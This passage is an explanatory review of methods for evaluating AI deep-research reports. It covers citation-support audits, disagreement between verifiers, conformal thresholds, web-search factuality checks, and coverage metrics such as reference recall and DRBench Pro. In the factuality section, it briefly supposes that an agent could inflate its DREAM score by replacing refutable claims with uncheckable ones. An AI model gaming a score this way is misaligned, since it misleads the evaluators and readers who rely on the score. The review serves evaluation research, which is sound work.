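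4. The model decides whether that text contains enough evidence for the statement, yes or no.

FACT produces two scores. The first, citation accuracy, is the share of a report's statement–page pairs that pass, averaged over all the tasks. A report with no pairs scores zero. The second, effective citations, is the average number of passing pairs per report.

The published results date from April and May 2025, so they describe old versions of the products, but they show how the two scores can favor different systems. Perplexity's agent had the highest accuracy of the four tested, 90%, with 31 effective citations per report. Google's had 81% accuracy and 111 effective citations. These figures imply that a typical report from Google's agent contained about 25 unsupported pairs, compared with three or four in one from Perplexity's. A ranking by effective citations would still put Google's agent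 far ahead.

Du and colleagues had people and their verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge the same 100 pairs. The verifier agreed on 96% of the pairs that people considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported, which is good performance, but on a small sample. FACT doesn't check statements without a citation, and it passes a false statement if the cited page contains the same error.

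### What audits of agents have found

Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models as research agents and checked three things about every citation in their reports: whether the link worked, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the claim. They call the last check "Fact Check", but it measures support, since it compares the claim only with the cited page. The results for six of the models were:

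| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

All 11 commercial models did well on the first two checks and much worse on the third. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, yet more than half of its citations did not support their claims. A reader who clicks on a few links and sees relevant pages would overestimate how well the sources support such a report.

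The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the verifier's verdicts by hand but do not report how often they agreed with the verifier. They also describe a test of 130 questions, but the table shows that some models produced a cited report for 83.3%, 93.3% or 96.7% of questions. Those percentages are possible with 30 questions but not with 130, so the table probably covers fewer questions than the paper states.

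In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. The paper's summary gives the average decline in supported claims as 42%, but it is 42 percentage points.

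The researchers suggest that models mix up facts from different sources when they have to combine many of them. That is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations. An agent that searches more may write more specific claims, which are harder to support, or longer passages, in which each citation has to cover more sentences. The paper also does not give the number of citations behind each percentage. A report based on two tool calls probably has few citations, so the high scores at two calls may be unreliable. GPT-5.4's score fell by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, but by only 9 between 10 and 100.

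Narayanan Venkit and colleagues designed DeepTRACE, which can distinguish a claim that has the wrong source attached from a claim that none of the report's sources support. For each answer, it builds two tables with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation matrix, a cell contains a 1 if the statement cites the source. In the factual-support matrix, a cell contains a 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. An accurate citation is a cell with a 1 in both tables, which gives two scores:

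citation accuracy = accurate citations ÷ all citations

citation thoroughness = accurate citations ÷ all cases in which a source supports a statement

The paper's example is an answer with seven citations. In ten cases, one of its sources supports one of its statements, and the answer cites that source for that statement in four of them. Accuracy is therefore 4 out of 7 (57%) and thoroughness is 4 out of 10 (40%). One of the six relevant statements has an empty row in the support matrix, which means that none of the sources support it.

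If another source in the report supports a claim, the evaluator can move the citation to it. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of repair on 1,375 questions for which people had marked the supporting passage. A simple ranking by shared words put the right passage first 69% of the time. But when they applied the method to agents' real citation errors, most of the claims had no support in any available passage.

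The DeepTRACE audit tested nine systems on 303 questions in August 2025. GPT-5's deep research mode did best among the research agents, with 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported by any listed source and a citation accuracy of 79%. Perplexity's agent had 97.5% of its relevant statements unsupported and a citation accuracy of 58%.

These results also need caution. GPT-5 was the verifier, and its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 test cases. The paper gives the citation accuracy of Google's agent as 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the table. For three of the seven systems in the same table, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. The paper defines these shares with different denominators, so there is no reason for them to total 100%.

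Only a few months earlier, Perplexity's agent had scored 90% for accuracy on FACT, and Google's had scored 81%. The questions were different and the products may have changed, but the verifier and the rules for extracting claims were also different. Human checks can produce high rates as well. Zhang, Mao and colleagues chose AI-written surveys that scored well on their benchmark, and three people who read 400 claims from them alongside the sources found direct support for 91%.

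### How much of the source the verifier reads

A verifier that sees only a source's title can tell whether the source is on the right topic, but usually not whether it supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues found that 94% of the pages cited in GPT-5.4's reports were on the right topic, but only 48% supported their claims. A title-only check would probably give those reports a score close to 94%. Hwang and colleagues' benchmark limits this inflation by giving at most half credit when only a title is available.

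Checking claims only against abstracts can make the score too high or too low. An abstract often gives the main result without all its conditions, so a claim that overstates the result may pass. A claim about a detail in the methods or a table may fail because the abstract omits it, even though the paper fully supports it.

Cutting off a long source after a fixed number of characters mostly makes reports look worse, because the supporting evidence may come after the cutoff. Goo and colleagues found that this shortcut made the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher. They moved a window through the whole passage so the verifier could find support anywhere in it. Onweller and colleagues gave their topic check only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If their support check used the same shortened text, some claims it rejected may have had support further down the page.

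Choosing the most relevant paragraphs works better than relying on an abstract. Li, Li and Wan compared a verifier that read the ten paragraphs most similar to the claim with one that read eight such paragraphs plus the abstract and conclusion. The first scored 88.0 and the second 83.9 on a 100-point accuracy measure that weights the four labels equally.

The agent that writes the report has the same problem. Chaganti gave a small model either the first 400 or the first 1,500 characters of each source it had retrieved. The sources supported 45% of the model's cited claims when it saw the shorter extracts and 58% when it saw the longer ones.

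### When verifiers disagree

Even with the full text, verifiers apply different standards. Goo and colleagues tested five on 208 scientific claims that people had already labelled:

| Verifier | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

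AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations, misses almost half of the unsupported claims. DeBERTa-NLI, a model that tests whether one text follows from another, catches nearly all of them but also rejects three-quarters of the supported claims.

Goo and colleagues then ran all five verifiers on the same set of AI-written scientific answers. The measured share of unsupported citations was about 3% with the most lenient verifier and between 14% and 18% with the strictest. The answers were identical, so the whole difference came from the verifiers. Two papers that report unsupported citation rates of 4% and 15% may therefore have tested equally reliable agents.

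The error rates in the table can't be used to correct for this because they don't apply to the agents' answers. DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of the supported claims in the labelled set but flagged at most 18% of all the citations in the agents' answers. It must have made far fewer false rejections there, perhaps because agents tend to stay close to their sources' wording.

The verifiers also flagged different citations. Goo and colleagues compared three verifiers on 300 cited sentences. The three mostly agreed about which citations were supported, but when one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. A majority vote would not solve the problem, because without human labels nobody knows which verifier's standard is right.

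Similar overall rates can hide this kind of disagreement. Chaganti had two verifiers judge the same 9,226 claims. One found support for 51.2% of them and the other for 52.1%, but they gave the same verdict on only 74.9%. The first accepted about 1,100 claims that the second rejected, and the second accepted about 1,200 that the first rejected, so the differences nearly cancelled out in the totals.

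Some of that 74.9% is luck. Two verifiers that each accepted about half of the claims at random would agree 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes this chance element:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.749 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.50

The two verifiers' level of agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. That may be enough to estimate an overall rate, but not to decide which sentences to delete from a particular report.

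Verifiers are more dependable for comparing two versions of a system. When Chaganti showed the writing model more of each source, the support rate rose by 13 percentage points with one verifier and 17 with the other. Chaganti also varied the score a claim needed for the first verifier to count it as supported. Raising this cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the support rate from 67% to 49% in one setting, but longer extracts increased support at every cutoff. Neither verifier had been compared with human judgments of these claims, so the true support rate is unknown.

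### Flagging with a guaranteed catch rate

An evaluator who cannot trust a verifier's own cutoff can choose a new one using human labels. Goo and colleagues do this with a statistical technique called split conformal prediction, which guarantees that the verifier will catch a chosen share of unsupported citations, on average. It requires a verifier that gives each citation a score, with low scores meaning that support is unlikely. The steps are:

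1. Collect a number of citations, *n*, that people have judged to be unsupported.
2. Score them with the verifier and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the share of unsupported citations to miss, called α. To catch 90%, α is 0.10.
4. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. The *k*th lowest score becomes the cutoff.
5. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the cutoff.

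Suppose people have found 25 unsupported citations. For a 90% catch rate, *k* is 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, which rounds up to 24, so the cutoff is the 24th lowest score.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as the 25, its score is equally likely to fall into any of 26 positions: below all the others, between two neighboring scores, or above them all. In 24 of those positions it is no higher than the cutoff, so the chance of catching it is 24 ÷ 26, or about 92%. This holds however good or bad the verifier is, but with a bad verifier the cutoff has to be so high that it flags many good citations too.

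Goo and colleagues' experiments matched the theory. With 25 labelled examples and a target of 90%, the method caught 92% of unsupported citations on average, while using the score below which 90% of the examples fell as the cutoff caught 85%. With about 200 examples, the two approaches gave nearly the same result. The method needs at least nine examples for a 90% target, because with fewer, the cutoff given by the formula would lie past the end of the list of scores.

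The weak point is the assumption that new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set the cutoff using easy examples, in which the claim was paired with an unrelated passage from the same paper. When they applied it to harder cases, where people had judged that a relevant passage did not support the claim, it caught only 37% of them instead of 90%. Onweller and colleagues' figures on relevant but unsupportive pages suggest that deep research agents tend to make the harder kind of mistake.

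The remedy is to set the cutoff using unsupported citations from the same agent and the same kind of question. This means more work for the evaluator, because someone has to find the examples and a stricter cutoff flags more good citations. If one citation in ten is unsupported, finding 25 examples means checking about 250 citations. Those 250 must be a random sample of the agent's citations. If the evaluator checks only citations that the verifier scored low, the cutoff will be too low to catch the unsupported ones that it scores high.

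## Checking whether the claims are true and up to date

A source can fully support a claim and still be wrong. To judge factual correctness, an evaluator therefore usually has to find evidence outside the report. Suppose that a bridge raised its toll from $4 to $5 last year, and that four AI reports mention the toll:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false or out of date |
|---|---|---|
| A cited source supports it | "The toll is $5", citing the operator's current price list | "The toll is $4", citing a three-year-old news article that gives this price |
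| No cited source supports it | "The toll is $5", with no citation | "The toll is $6", citing a page about traffic |

A citation check passes the claims in the top row and fails or skips those in the bottom row. As a test of truth, it is wrong about two of the four reports, because it passes the old toll and does not pass the correct toll that lacks a citation.

Real agents can score very differently on citations and on factual correctness. Ben Avraham and colleagues ran three open-source agents on the 50 English questions in DeepResearch Bench. Tongyi Deep Research cited no sources but had the highest score for factual correctness, 59 out of 100. LangChain's agent attached sources to most of its claims and had the lowest, 46. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers repeated the scoring with two other judge models.

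### False claims with matching citations

Ben Avraham and colleagues also tested whether a citation check can detect a false claim when the cited source supports it. They wrote 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a true claim with a reliable source and a false claim on the same subject with a source that supported it. One false claim was that drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles, an old rule that many websites still repeat.

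The researchers assembled batches of 15 claims and raised the share of false ones step by step from none to all. They gave each batch to FACT, the citation check described above, and to the factuality check in DREAM, their own evaluator, which searches the web for evidence. FACT's score stayed at about 100% even when every claim was false. DREAM's score fell nearly in proportion as the share of false claims rose.

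FACT's result was guaranteed because the researchers chose sources that agreed with the false claims. It therefore can't show how often real reports contain well-cited falsehoods.

DREAM could have failed its test, so its result is more informative, but the test was small and easy, and the researchers were testing their own metric. Many of the false claims were famous myths, such as that the Earth is flat or that people use only 10% of their brains. A web search finds plenty of pages that debunk these, and the judge model could probably have rejected them without searching. An outdated sales figure for a small industry would be much harder to catch. At least one pair of true and false claims is also questionable, because the two claims are about different quantities. The "false" claim is that about 46% of bitcoin transactions are illegal, and the "true" one is that under 1% of total cryptocurrency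 volume is illegal.

### Reports that used to be right

In another experiment, Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 20 questions with fast-changing answers, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. An open-source agent wrote three reports on each question. One used information up to December 2025. For the other two, the researchers simulated research done in January 2025 and January 2024 by telling the agent the cutoff date and removing later pages from its search results.

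They scored the reports with DREAM's coverage score and with RACE, the part of DeepResearch Bench in which an AI judge grades the whole report. To compute the coverage score, an agent researches the question on the current web and turns the essential facts into yes/no questions. The score is the share of these facts that the report contains.

| Average score | December 2025 | January 2025 | January 2024 |
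|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM coverage | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |
| RACE comprehensiveness | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| RACE insight | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |

The criteria for the TikTok question explain the difference. RACE's criteria required the report to give the deadline for TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the US business and explain how the government could extend it. A report from January 2025 could meet both criteria even though the deadline has since changed. DREAM's criteria required the report to give January 23, 2026 as the current deadline and mention a deal signed in December 2025, which an old report could not do.

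RACE's comprehensiveness score was higher for the January 2025 report than for the current one on 10 of the 20 questions. The average stayed level largely because of one question, about a US bitcoin reserve, on which the outdated report scored 79 and the current one 48. Without that question, the average would have fallen from 50.1 to 48.5, which is still far less than the fall of almost 35 points in DREAM's score, which dropped on 18 of the 20 questions.

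The sample is small, with twenty questions and only one report for each date, and here too the researchers were testing their own metric. The test's design also partly guarantees DREAM's result, because the questions ask about events that the older reports could not have covered. An evaluator would want such questions, but the score measures missing news more directly than false statements. A report that doesn't mention the deal loses a point, just like one that confidently gives the old deadline, though only the second misleads readers.

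### Giving the evaluator a search engine

Ben Avraham and colleagues argue that an evaluator should have abilities similar to those of the agent it evaluates, a principle they call capability parity. They therefore favor evaluators that search. A judge model that relies on its memory or a fixed checklist can't detect that a deadline moved last month.

They concede that checking claims through repeated searches is slower and more expensive than asking a model for a score, and that it stops working when an outside search service does. The method also introduces retrieval bias, because the verdict depends on which pages the search engine returns. An agent and its evaluator may well use the same search engine, so if an outdated figure dominates the results, the evaluator can find the same wrong pages and confirm the agent's error.

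Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, give another reason to search beyond the cited sources, which is that a source may be disputed or cherry-picked. Their verifier, DeepFact-Eval, takes one sentence of a report and works as follows:

1. It reads the whole report to establish what the sentence means in context.
2. It writes several different search queries, so that it finds a range of relevant documents.
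3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a language model summarizes each one.
4. It asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details that the summary left out.
5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, and if its budget allows, it searches again. Otherwise it labels the sentence supported, inconclusive or contradicted, and explains why.

Huang and colleagues compared this with other verifiers on 621 claims from 15 research reports. SAFE and VeriScore are fact-checkers that read only the short extracts in search results. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that the team used as a verifier. All of them ran on GPT-4.1.

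| Verifier | Correct verdicts | Supported claims it accepted | Accepted claims that were supported | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |

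The fact-checkers that read only extracts rejected most of the supported claims. Evidence for a research claim is often spread through a document, and these programs tend to reject a claim when no extract states it directly. GPT-Researcher made the opposite mistake, accepting claims when the pages it found were only on the same topic. About 59% of the test claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have scored higher than both SAFE and VeriScore.

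DeepFact-Eval's lead may be somewhat inflated. Experts settled the test's labels after reading verdicts and reasons from several verifiers, including two versions of DeepFact-Eval, so the labels may favor its verdicts. But its verdicts also matched the existing labels on 84.6% and 82.0% of claims in two older fact-checking datasets that were made without it.

At these prices, checking a report with 200 claims would cost about $232 one claim at a time, or $42 in groups of ten. Checking only the most important claims is a reasonable compromise. DREAM checks 30 claims per report.

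DREAM's factuality check also takes a useful precaution against confirmation bias. To test the claim that inflation dropped to 2%, it searches for "current inflation rate" and leaves the figure out of the query. It then goes through the results once for passages that support the claim and once for passages that contradict it. Its score is:

factuality = (supported + ½ × partly supported) ÷ (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

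The score leaves out claims that the verifier could neither confirm nor refute. Suppose 12 of a report's 30 claims are supported, 4 are partly supported, 4 are contradicted and 10 are unverifiable. With half credit for the partly supported claims, the score is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%, even though the verifier fully confirmed only 40% of the claims. An agent could raise its score by replacing claims that are easy to refute with claims that nobody can check, so an evaluator should report the unverifiable share alongside the score.

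Some claims can't be verified, however good the search is. Huang and colleagues point out that their verifier can only compare a claim with published work. It can't run an experiment to settle a question that the literature doesn't address or on which findings conflict.

### Claims without a citation

A cheaper method works for some uncited claims, because a sentence often relies on a source that the report cited earlier. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, have a language model sort every claim in a report into six types:

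| Type of claim | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| Has its own citation | Checks the cited source |
| Relies on a citation earlier in the same section | Checks that source |
| Relies on a citation in a previous section | Checks that source |
| Restates the report's own content, as in a summary | Nothing |
| Needs no source, such as common knowledge | Nothing |
| Needs a source but has none | Nothing |

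When a claim relies on an earlier citation, the model identifies the sentence the claim depends on, and the verifier uses that sentence's sources. In a test on 131 such claims, this method found about 74% of the right sources, and about 71% of the sources it picked were right. A simpler method, which collected every citation in a wide window around the claim, found 93% of the right sources, but only 56% of the sources it collected were right.

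Han and colleagues call the resulting score "claim factuality", but it measures whether the report's own sources support its claims, since the verifier reads only those sources. It also leaves out claims that need a source but have none, and those most need an outside search. A report full of unsourced assertions could therefore score well, though DEER's separate score for evidence coverage would fall.

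The method's verification step costs less than a dollar per 1,000 claims, but it raises many false alarms. People labelled a sample of claims and found 82 supported and five unsupported. The low-cost setting the researchers chose matched the human labels 77% of the time, while a verifier that accepted every claim would have matched them 94% of the time. The chosen setting did better, at 88.5%, on a set that included false claims made by altering true ones.

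### Whether a cited document is still in force

Laws, medical guidelines and technical standards are regularly replaced by new versions. To catch citations of old versions, an evaluator might give an AI judge a register of which documents have replaced which. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when the register has gaps.

They took 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced and wrote answers that cited the old ones. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, without any sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement. With a complete register, each of four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements, so that the register listed 24 of the old standards as still in force. The judges caught this many of those 24:

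| Judge | No register | Register with gaps | Register with gaps, plus a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges mostly followed the register even when the documents in front of them suggested it was wrong. A one-sentence warning restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly said that 8 of 48 older standards had been replaced when newer ones had only updated them, compared with none when it saw the register without it.

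Shah and colleagues also included answers that cited an old standard on a date when it was still current. In a pilot study, one open model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date. That model would have had an excellent score on a test made up only of outdated citations.

The verifier needs a clear rule about which date to check claims against. In *AgenticFinBench*, a benchmark of finance questions (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), words like "latest" refer to the time when the agent wrote its answer. Only evidence about a particular period can refute a claim about that period. Under this rule, a change in the facts in June does not make a report written in March wrong, but someone reading it in July still needs to know that it is out of date.

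### When the verifier is wrong

Failing to find support for a claim does not show that the claim is false. Zhou and colleagues applied this distinction to answers that 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it gave to 230 finance questions. Their auditor first looked for each claim in the agent's own record of retrieved pages, tool results and calculations. It then judged whether the claim was true, searching for outside evidence when the record was not enough. They counted a claim as a hallucination only if the record did not support it and other evidence contradicted it.

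If every claim missing from a system's record had counted as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would have been false alarms, depending on the system, because outside evidence confirmed them. For example, fewer than 1% of GPT-6 Astra's answers contained a hallucination, but about 15% of its claims were true without appearing in its record. Many of these claims presumably came from its training.

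If a tool returns a wrong number and the agent repeats it, the claim is false but the record supports it, so it is not a hallucination by this definition. The hallucination rate is therefore lower than the full error rate. The benchmark's overall quality score does take off points for such errors once the auditor confirms them.

The auditor agreed with financial experts 92% of the time on whether 1,372 claims missing from the agents' records were true, roughly as often as the experts agreed with each other. But few claims in the benchmark were hallucinations, so the 92% figure doesn't show how often the auditor was right when it called a claim false.

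Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured exactly that. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against five passages retrieved from the guidelines. The researchers then reviewed all 606 claims that the smaller model had marked as refuted:

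| What the review found | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guidelines, so the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different edition of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

About half of the errors the verifier flagged were real. The 606 claims include only 160 distinct ones, because the researchers ran the check three times with each of four search methods. The percentages may not apply to research reports, because the answers were short and the verifier searched a fixed collection of guidelines instead of the web.

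The verifier also missed errors. A doctor reviewed 100 of the claims it had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and the results imply that about 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so it would have missed about 450 errors while catching 284. The estimate of missed errors is rough, with a plausible range of 95 to 963.

A single run of the check caught 36% to 41% of the known errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Of the claims flagged with all four search methods, 56% were genuine errors, compared with 26% of those flagged with only one. A second opinion from GPT-5.4 was less useful for removing false alarms, because it upheld 82% of the correct flags but also 48% of the false ones.

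If an agent rewrites the claims that a verifier flags, false alarms can introduce new errors. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 do this, and 17 of the 49 genuine errors left in the final answers came from the corrections. Some of these claims had been right before the rewrite. An evaluator should therefore read the evidence against a flagged claim before asking an agent to change it.

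## Checking what the report leaves out

The checks on citations and facts start from sentences in the report, so they can't detect what it omits. A report of three safe sentences could pass all of them. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that factuality checks cannot penalize missing knowledge.

Omissions are also the hardest errors for a reader to see. A reader who doubts a claim can check its source, but nothing on the page shows that a study is missing, and the people who most need a report are the least likely to know what it should include. For example, the earlier paragraph about coated windows read just as well without the study of heating bills.

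To measure what a report leaves out, an evaluator needs something outside the report to compare it with, such as a list of the works, facts or topics it should contain. Someone has to choose what goes on the list, so the score partly measures how closely the report matches their choices.

### The references of an expert review

The simplest standard is the reference list of a published review on the same topic:

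reference recall = works cited by both the report and the expert review ÷ works cited by the expert review

*SurGE* (Su, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from computer science surveys that had each been cited at least 20 times and approved by two annotators. The surveys cite 66 works on average. Six AI systems wrote surveys on topics from this set, using a shared collection of about a million papers. Their reference recall, the share of the original survey's references that they also cited, ranged from 2.1% to 8.7%, but an AI judge gave their content between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. The judge scored fluency, clarity, repetition and errors, so missing papers could not lower the score. Most of the systems ran on a small model that is now old, so current agents would probably find more.

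If the evaluator can see what the agent retrieved, reference recall splits into two parts. Chaganti writes it as:

reference recall = retrieval recall × utilization

Retrieval recall is the share of the expert's references that the agent found, and utilization is the share of those that it cited. In SurGE, the search stage gave each system 100 papers, which included about 37% of the expert's references. The best system cited 8.7% of the expert's references, so its utilization was about 24%. Su and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the selection and writing stage, because a search returning 1,000 papers would have found 68% of the expert's references. But the systems never saw the other 900 papers, so the search also caused much of the shortfall.

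Chaganti's small agent had a different weakness. Its search found fewer than half of the papers that experts cited, but the agent cited most of the ones it found. Even when Chaganti gave the model every expert-cited paper, it cited only about 60% of them.

Reference recall is easy to measure once a suitable review exists, because software can match the titles. Many questions have no such review, and a market report that relies on company filings and news has few titles to match.

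The main objection is that an expert review is only one of many good selections of sources. *SurveyForge* (2025) compares surveys' references with an expert-curated list, and good human-written surveys score only 0.63. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of evaluation practice, note that the formula is closer to precision than recall. If so, over a third of the works cited in good human surveys are missing from the experts' list. A score of 60% may therefore be excellent, and it is better to compare a report's score with that of a human review on the same topic than with 100%.

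The chosen review may also be poor. Zhang, Mao and colleagues object that benchmarks select reference surveys largely by citation counts and structure. They had people rate 446 surveys that had passed a citation threshold, and only 178 met their standard for academic value.

### The pull of famous papers

Models tend to cite well-known works. In Naser's test, ten models gave references from memory. The real ones had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, compared with medians between 50 and 100 for the four fields. Between 77% and 92% of these references were free to read, compared with roughly half of all published work. *Who Gets Cited?* describes earlier experiments in which models also favored prestigious venues and short titles.

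An agent with this bias can still get an acceptable recall score, because expert reviews cite famous papers too. The agent can match those and miss the specialized studies that a reader might want a review to find. An evaluator can check for this by calculating recall separately for the most-cited and least-cited works on the expert's list.

AI models can favor particular papers even when the signs of fame are hidden. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 120 papers on one machine-learning topic, replaced the authors' names and the years, and hid the citation counts. It then showed eleven models random sets of 30 papers and let them cite at most ten from each set. The 12 papers each model cited most received 23% to 30% of its citations, compared with 16% under random choice. Each model also never cited 2 to 20 of the papers, although each paper appeared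 about 30 times. The models may have recognized some papers from their titles and abstracts.

Eight experts did part of the same task, and their combined choices looked no more concentrated than random ones. This result supports the view that many selections are defensible, but it is weak evidence of how experts in general choose, because one person completed 41 of the experts' 53 sets.

### Lists of required facts

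A report can contain the right information while citing different papers. To allow for this, an evaluator can list the facts that a good answer needs, which researchers often call nuggets, and count how many appear:

fact coverage = required facts in the report ÷ required facts on the list

In an invented example, an expert review of whether planted roofs reduce flooding cites ten works, A to J. An AI report on the same question cites five, but only D and H are among those ten.

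| Required fact | Expert review cites | AI report cites | In the AI report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted roofs hold back half of the year's rain | A, B, C | K | Yes |
| They hold back less in heavy storms | D, E | D | Yes |
| Deeper soil holds more water | F | L | Yes |
| They work less well in winter | G | M | Yes |
| A few roofs barely affect a city's floods | H | H | Yes |
| Ponds store the same water more cheaply | I, J | – | No |

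Reference recall is 2 out of 10 (20%), and fact coverage is 5 out of 6 (83%). Reference recall is low mainly because the report cites other studies for the same facts. A report could just as easily score 100% on reference recall and poorly on fact coverage by naming all ten works in one sentence and describing none of them.

Fact coverage gives all six facts equal weight, but for a city deciding whether to pay for planted roofs, the missing fact about ponds may matter more than the other five.

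Fact lists take more work than reference lists, because someone has to write one for each question and then judge whether the report contains each fact. *ResearchQA* (2025) automates much of this. A language model extracts requirements from published surveys in 75 fields and leaves out any that repeat an item already on the list, since a repeated item would count twice. In one version, the model also writes requirements without using the surveys, then chooses the most important items from both lists.

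Each source of facts has its own bias. Lists taken from surveys omit whatever the surveys missed and any findings published after them, while lists from a model's memory favor what it learned in training. According to Zhang and colleagues, experts validated ResearchQA in only eight of its 75 fields. Like any comparison with an expert's text, fact coverage doesn't count useful content beyond the list.

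### Points pooled from several answers

Evaluators can also build the list from the answers themselves. ScholarQA-CS2, the scientific benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined, does this for computer science questions. It belongs to *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of tests for research agents. A language model goes through several systems' answers to a question and extracts the key points and their details. It marks each point as "answer critical" or merely "valuable", and similar points go into one cluster. An AI judge then scores a report against each cluster, which gives:

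answer recall = necessary points covered by the report ÷ necessary points in the pool

Pooling needs no expert review and can turn up points that one person writing a list would have forgotten. But a point that no system found never enters the pool, so every report can omit it without penalty. A system whose answer went into the pool may also have an advantage over a newcomer, because its own points helped set the standard.

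Using models from several companies offers less protection against omissions than one might expect. The eleven models in Alemohammad and colleagues' study came from three companies and largely preferred the same papers. Even the best mixture of them kept 55% of the excess concentration. The study measured which papers the models chose, not which facts, but if their choices of facts overlap as much, their pooled answers will have large gaps. Adding points from human experts is the obvious remedy, but it gives up most of the savings.

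### Maps of a field

A plain list of required knowledge doesn't show whether a report touches on every part of a subject or explores two parts thoroughly. DRBench Pro, published in October 2026, arranges that knowledge as a tree to try to measure both breadth and depth.

Huang, Yan and colleagues began with 48 Wikipedia articles in 24 domains, on subjects such as the Cray-1 supercomputer and the Treaty of Waitangi. They followed links from each article up to three steps away. Claude Opus 4.8 chose which links to keep, grouped the resulting branches into coherent research topics, and wrote a broad research question for each topic. The 144 questions each have ten branches and about 306 criteria (44,102 criteria in all). The agents see only the question, and each criterion tests whether their report covers one relationship between two linked subjects.

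An AI judge marks each relationship as covered (*x* = 1) or not (*x* = 0), and partial coverage counts as 0. For a relationship at the end of a chain, breadth and depth both equal *x*. Further up:

breadth = 0.6*x* + 0.4 × (average breadth of the relationships directly below)

depth = 0.25*x* + 0.75 × *d* × (0.75 + 0.25*x*)

Here *d* is a weighted average of the depth scores directly below, in which the best counts twice as much as the second best, and so on. Suppose a relationship has two others below it, and a report covers the upper one and one of the lower two. The upper relationship's breadth is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. *d* is 2/3, so its depth is 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75. If the report covers only that lower relationship, the upper one's breadth falls to 0.20 and its depth to about 0.38.

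The report's overall breadth is the plain average over the ten branches. Depth again gives more weight to the best branches, so a report can earn a good depth score by exploring a few of them well. Overall coverage is the square root of breadth × depth, so a low score on either reduces it.

Huang, Yan and colleagues tested 16 agents. These are some of the results:

| Agent | Overall coverage | Breadth | Depth |
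|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with web search | 57.0% | 53.1% | 61.9% |
| Grok 4.5 with web search | 51.0% | 49.1% | 53.7% |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.5% | 45.8% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 47.8% | 43.1% | 54.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.1% | 40.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, searching Wikipedia only | 32.0% | 30.4% | 34.8% |

Perplexity's agent was about as deep as o3 but narrower, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

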